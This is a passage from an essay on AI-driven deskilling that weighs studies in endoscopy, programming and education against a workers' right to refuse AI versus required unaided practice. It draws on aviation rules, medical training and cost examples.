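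Critics doubt that it did, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

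A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. That difference could easily be chance. Given the size of the trial, a true fall to about 23% is still possible, but one as steep as the Polish drop looks unlikely.

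Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work without AI again. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, a habit they could plausibly drop.

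A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors may have paid the AI little attention. It didn't help them even while it was on, when they found polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies, and some disliked its sound alerts. People who ignore a tool won't lose much skill to it, so the trial provides little evidence about workers who rely on AI heavily. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that nobody has an established solution to skill loss yet.

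### Beginners

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning, because researchers have tested this with random assignment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. That group also didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

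More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, but they were new to this library. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. Within the AI group, the four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been better at learning anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how the two groups would have compared after a month on the job.

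Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, some people used AI while practicing 12 fraction problems and others did not, and then everyone was given three more problems without AI. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 73% and skipped 11%.

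That gap was probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone before the practice began, and the gap shrank, with people given the AI solving 71% of the problems and those without it solving 77%. Most of the gap came from people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%. The 37 people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, although they had done no better than the rest on the opening test. They are the closest these experiments come to workers who refuse AI, but they may have done well because they were unusually determined.

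Other studies also suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam than those who never had AI, but those with a tutor designed to make them work through the problems did no worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People's later performance depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who got feedback on their use of an AI assistant scored about as well on an unaided test as people who had no AI.

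A few results show gains from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The higher rate after removal than before AI could reflect learning, but the increase disappears after adjustment for differences between patients, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Tsipursky also mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI's help.

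Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a test outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after losing access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The beginners had apparently been relying on a tool that made their work worse. Today's models write much better code, so a ban now would probably slow beginners down, whatever its effect on their learning.

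It seems fairly clear that people who let AI do the thinking learn less from a task, but much less clear that experienced people lose skills they already have, or that any loss lasts.

### Checking what AI produces

Workers can also keep a skill but not apply it. In the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, clinicians let more than half of an AI tool's actively harmful recommendations into their final notes, even though they were free to reject them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, links such deference to skill loss. Each decision to accept the AI's answer may be reasonable and efficient, but making many such decisions leaves people without enough practice.

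Someone who refuses to use AI can't approve a bad AI recommendation on her own cases. But if she also refuses to review her colleagues' AI-assisted work, the person best able to catch their mistakes never sees them. An employer that wanted to benefit from her skill could ask her to do some of the same cases independently, then compare her results with theirs. This would reveal errors on both sides without requiring her to use AI.

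### When a right to refuse would help

A profession has to keep training people who can work without AI, so it matters who refuses as well as how many do. Suppose a profession has 900 members who each work for 30 years, with 30 people joining every year, and it needs 90 who can work without AI. If 180 members refuse AI, twice as many as it needs, but all of them are within ten years of retirement, it will have none left in ten years unless younger members start refusing too. Three refusers among each year's 30 recruits would maintain the 90, as long as they stayed for their whole careers. If half the refusers left soon after training, it would take six a year.

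Beginners are least likely to refuse AI, because it often helps them most. In Norway, it raised the detection rate of inexperienced doctors but not that of experienced ones. A beginner who refuses gives up more performance than an expert would, when she most needs to prove her ability.

She may also give up a good teacher. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside experts and accept low wages in return. They would pay more to work with the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, and can't accept a wage below zero. When machines take over entry-level tasks, beginners' labor is worth less. In the model, the best experts then take on fewer beginners, and some beginners learn from less skilled experts instead. This can slow growth even if the number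 of entry-level jobs stays the same.

A right to refuse AI doesn't oblige experts to take on beginners. It could even make things worse for a beginner who exercises it, because her labor, already cheap, would also be slower. However, Ide also shows that a technology can improve learning if it saves experts enough time to supervise more beginners.

People who refuse AI also need unaided work to practice on. A translator who may decline AI but receives only machine drafts to correct will get better at correcting them rather than at translating. Refusers need to keep their jobs too, because an employer that dismisses a skilled worker for missing a quota loses her skill.

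### Whether refusers can bring others back

People might want to return to unaided work if AI disappointed them or became expensive. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models when they could do so. Everyone in the model can stop using AI at any time and nobody has an employer, so in effect they all have a perfect right to refuse.

Each person has a skill between 0 and 1, which rises with unaided practice and falls with AI use. Unaided work pays an amount equal to the person's skill, while AI-assisted work pays everyone the same amount, *b*. From time to time, people look at a randomly chosen colleague and are more likely to copy her way of working if she earns more.

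A population of experts, who all earn 1, takes up AI only if *b* is above 1. But once everyone depends on AI, someone who stops using it has almost no skill and earns almost nothing. She has to regain enough skill to attract imitators before she gives up herself. When differences in pay have only a weak influence on whom people copy, refusers can bring back the rest only if

*b* < ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is larger if people relearn quickly or change their way of working rarely. With ρ at 0.4, the value Lambiotte mostly uses, the limit is 0.29. If *b* is 0.6, a population of experts therefore keeps working without AI, but a population that has lost its skill keeps using AI, even though its members would each earn two-thirds more as unaided experts.

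A temporary advantage for AI can leave people dependent on it after the advantage ends. In Lambiotte's simulations, this happened when *b* was raised from 0.6 to 1.2 for about 16 units of time and then returned to 0.6. If people reconsider how they work about once a week, that is roughly four months of, for example, unusually low prices.

In the model, a right to refuse would do more if people used it for long stretches. If they changed their way of working half as often, ρ would double to 0.8 and the limit would rise to 0.44. In one set of simulations, a unit of skill influenced the outcome about three times as much when it belonged to someone working without AI as when it belonged to an AI user, whose skill was fading.

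These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out retirement, training and employers. It also assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. Where AI already does a task better than experts, *b* is above 1 and refusers cannot win others back, however fast people relearn.

### Who pays for staying skilled

A worker who stays in practice usually bears most of the cost and gets only some of the benefit. Suppose a claims clerk does enough cases without AI to keep her judgment sharp, which loses her $3,000 a year in bonuses. About once a year the AI system goes wrong for a week, and her skill prevents $10,000 of losses. She gets $1,000 of this in overtime, her firm saves $4,000, and policyholders with valid claims save $5,000. Staying in practice leaves her $2,000 a year worse off, so she will stop if she is free to choose and thinks only of her income, even though others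 gain $9,000 from it.

Her firm could solve this by paying her $2,000 and still come out $2,000 ahead. But it might expect to hire a skilled clerk from a rival whenever it needed one. If that made keeping her skills up worth only $1,500 to the firm, it wouldn't pay. If every firm planned to hire from the others, there would eventually be no skilled clerks to hire. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes organizations reasoning like this firm about entry-level jobs. Each keeps the savings from cutting them, but the resulting shortage of experts affects them all.

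*Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a rat race in which people use AI heavily to keep up with one another, though all of them would prefer that everyone used it less. It also treats society's ability to check AI's work as a shared good that shrinks a little whenever someone stops practicing.

The most ambitious version of the argument is that relying on AI could erode what a whole community knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to the community's knowledge. AI advice about their situation gives them less reason to make the effort. Their decisions improve at first, but the community's knowledge stops growing and then shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge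 eventually disappears. People in the model are therefore best off with moderately accurate AI advice, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making it less precise.

The collapse occurs in a model and depends on the model's assumptions. One of them is that AI can't fully replace people as a source of new knowledge, which looks less safe now than when the paper was written. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) sets aside the more catastrophic framing but accepts the basic problem, that a market won't reward people enough for learning that benefits others. It recommends institutions such as professional standards bodies, open repositories and universities.

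All of this weakens the case for relying on a right to refuse. People refuse AI for personal reasons such as religion, pride or dislike of the software, so there are no grounds to expect that the number who refuse will match the number patients or policyholders need.

### The case for required practice

The main alternative to individual refusal is to make employers or regulators responsible for ensuring that workers practise without AI. Everyone whose skill matters would do some work without it, whether or not they wanted to, and use it the rest of the time.

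This would keep workers from falling behind their colleagues, and nobody would have to tell a manager that she objected to AI. In the earlier quota example, a worker made 100 units a week without AI and 130 with it. If everyone worked without AI for one day in ten, each person would make an average of 127 units a week, or 2.3% fewer. Someone who refused AI altogether would make 23% fewer than colleagues who always used it.

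A duty would also reach people who like AI, including beginners and those who check its work, and it would let clients have AI's help most of the time. A hospital could choose how many doctors to keep in practice, and in which skills, instead of depending on who happened to object. If the Norwegian result holds more generally, experienced workers may need only occasional periods without AI. *AI as Teammate* calls restoring lost practice the most straightforward remedy in principle, because tests can show when someone is no longer competent.

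There are good objections to a duty to practise without AI. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, and one day in ten may be plenty for an expert but far too little for someone who has never learned the skill. Employers may treat the practice as a formality, and clients may get worse service on practice days. The duty also doesn't help a worker like David Durman, who objects to using AI at all and would still have to use it on the other nine days. A worker could have both this protection and a right to refuse, but they serve different purposes.

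### What pilots have to practice

Aviation has the longest experience with this problem, since automation flies airliners for about 90% of their time in the air. Pilots can't realistically refuse it. Above 29,000 feet, where planes may pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other, the normal procedure is to let the autopilot hold the altitude.

People don't always foresee which skills will fade. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even if they rarely did. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognizing an instrument failure. Lambiotte cites separate research finding that automating flight planning weakens the mental skills it replaces. If office work is similar,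 people who use AI may stay fluent at writing or coding for years but lose their sense of what to do when something goes wrong.

Pilots may also misjudge their own manual flying skills. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying?* reports that the US Transportation Department made this point, citing a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Workers who are sure they could still manage without AI may also be wrong, which is a reason to test them.

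American airline pilots must pass regular checks and must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train them in simulators to fly several maneuvers by hand. But the advice on flying by hand during ordinary flights is voluntary. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, offers "guidance and recommended practices". AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* noted that the draft wasn't prescriptive.

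Oversight has been weak too. The FAA had been encouraging more manual flying since 2013. PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the agency wasn't well placed to know how often pilots flew by hand. Only 5 of 19 airline simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, the skill of watching the automation and the flight path. These findings show that a regulator may learn little about whether its recommendation is followed when nobody has to report on it. They predate the 2019 training requirements and the 2022 guidance, so practice may have improved since.

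Required practice can add very little to what each customer pays. Suppose an extra day in the simulator costs $3,000 a year per pilot, and each flight has two pilots and 150 passengers. If each pilot makes 300 flights a year, the extra day adds about 13 cents to each ticket. An airline might still hesitate to add the day alone, because passengers can't see the difference and choose partly on price. It has little reason to hesitate if all its competitors have to do the same.

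### Training cases, examinations and staffing

Medicine has no comparable general rule that doctors must do some cases without AI. Such a rule would fit easily into existing training, since American residency programs in many specialties already require a minimum number of procedures. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

But unaided training cases may harm patients. On the Norwegian figures, an inexperienced doctor who did 100 colonoscopies without AI would find polyps in about eight fewer patients than she would with it. A hospital could avoid most of these misses by hiding the AI's marks from the trainee and showing them to a supervisor, who would step in if the trainee missed something. A trainee couldn't arrange this by refusing AI on her own.

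A hospital would also find it hard to tell whether an individual doctor's skill was slipping. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change of five percentage points reliably. A doctor who does 100 unaided colonoscopies and finds polyps in 30% of them could easily have got 25% or 35% by chance. A hospital can check that doctors do their unaided cases much more easily than it can check whether those cases preserve their skill.

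Unaided exams test skill directly only when they are supervised. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. This stopped once the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and recorded people's screens. FutureEd reports that after ChatGPT's release, students' accuracy on math word problems in supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60%, while their results on unsupervised work improved. ACCA, an accountancy body based in Britain, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating with AI.

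A licensing exam gives everyone entering a profession a reason to learn the skills it tests, even if they plan to use AI for the rest of their careers. But it doesn't keep them in practice afterwards unless they have to retake it, as pilots in effect do.

Minimum staffing rules keep people in the job but don't make them practice. Large American airliners must have at least two pilots however good the autopilot is, and California hospitals must have at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary medical and surgical wards. Automated terminals on the Pacific coast have similar minimums. These rules are easy to enforce and protect jobs that beginners could learn in, but a second pilot who only watches the automation may not be much help when it fails. Staffing rules probably work best alongside required practice.

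| Rule | Who pays | How anyone checks | If it binds all competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator practice for pilots | Airlines, then passengers | Examiners watch, and airlines keep records | No airline under the rule can save money by skipping it |
| Flying by hand on ordinary flights | Airlines, though it costs little | Flight data could show it, but nobody has to report it | It is only a recommendation |
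| Training cases without AI | Hospitals, and patients if nobody supervises | Software can log when AI was on | Hospitals can't attract trainees by offering an easier program |
| Unaided examinations | Candidates and examining bodies | Supervision in person | New entrants face the same test, but qualified workers don't |
| Minimum staffing | Employers, then customers | Counting people | Firms can't cut below the minimum, but can still require AI |

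Even a binding practice requirement can't stop a company from sending its translation or accounting to a country without one. Such requirements are therefore easiest to sustain where the work must be done locally or by licensed people.

### Skills that aren't worth keeping

Some skills can be lost without much harm. Newspaper readers lost very little when computers ended the compositor's craft. A doctor who lets an AI scribe write her notes may also lose little, unless writing them is how she notices gaps in her reasoning. Belshaw (2026) argues in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* that losing a skill can be fine if the person chooses to lose it and it no longer has value to her, and that what matters is who decides.

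One way to decide whether to keep a skill in practice is to compare the cost of practice with the harm it prevents. Suppose a translation agency uses AI for medicine leaflets, and each year there is a 10% chance that the AI gets a dose wrong in a way that only a translator who keeps in practice would notice. Such a mistake would do $500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year. If a translator who keeps in practice would catch 80% of these mistakes, keeping one is worth $40,000 a year, which justifies a cost of $10,000. A second translator who worked independently would catch 80% of what the first one missed, but that is worth only another $8,000, less than the $10,000 cost. The agency might also find that nobody needs to practice laying out a page by hand, because anyone can see when a page looks wrong.

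A skill is more worth keeping when harm may come too quickly for anyone to relearn it or call in help, as it does when an autopilot disconnects. It is also more worth keeping when mistakes are hard to see without it, or when people need it to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and concepts in their quiz because people need these to judge whether AI's code is right. They left out code writing partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when AI can write code.

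Whoever decides should consider harm to people outside the firm. Employers may ignore harm to patients, and workers may overrate skills that took them years to learn. Where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, a regulator is probably better placed to decide than either.

The answer will also change as AI improves. If the chance of a wrong dose fell from 10% a year to 1%, keeping even one translator in practice would be worth only $4,000, less than it costs. A second AI system that caught the first one's mistakes could have the same effect. But the agency would need a reliable estimate of the error rate, which would be hard to get if nobody there could recognize a mistake. A year without reported errors could mean that the AI made no errors or that nobody noticed them. Before it stopped maintaining the skill, the agency could pay an outside translator to check a random sample of leaflets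 without AI.
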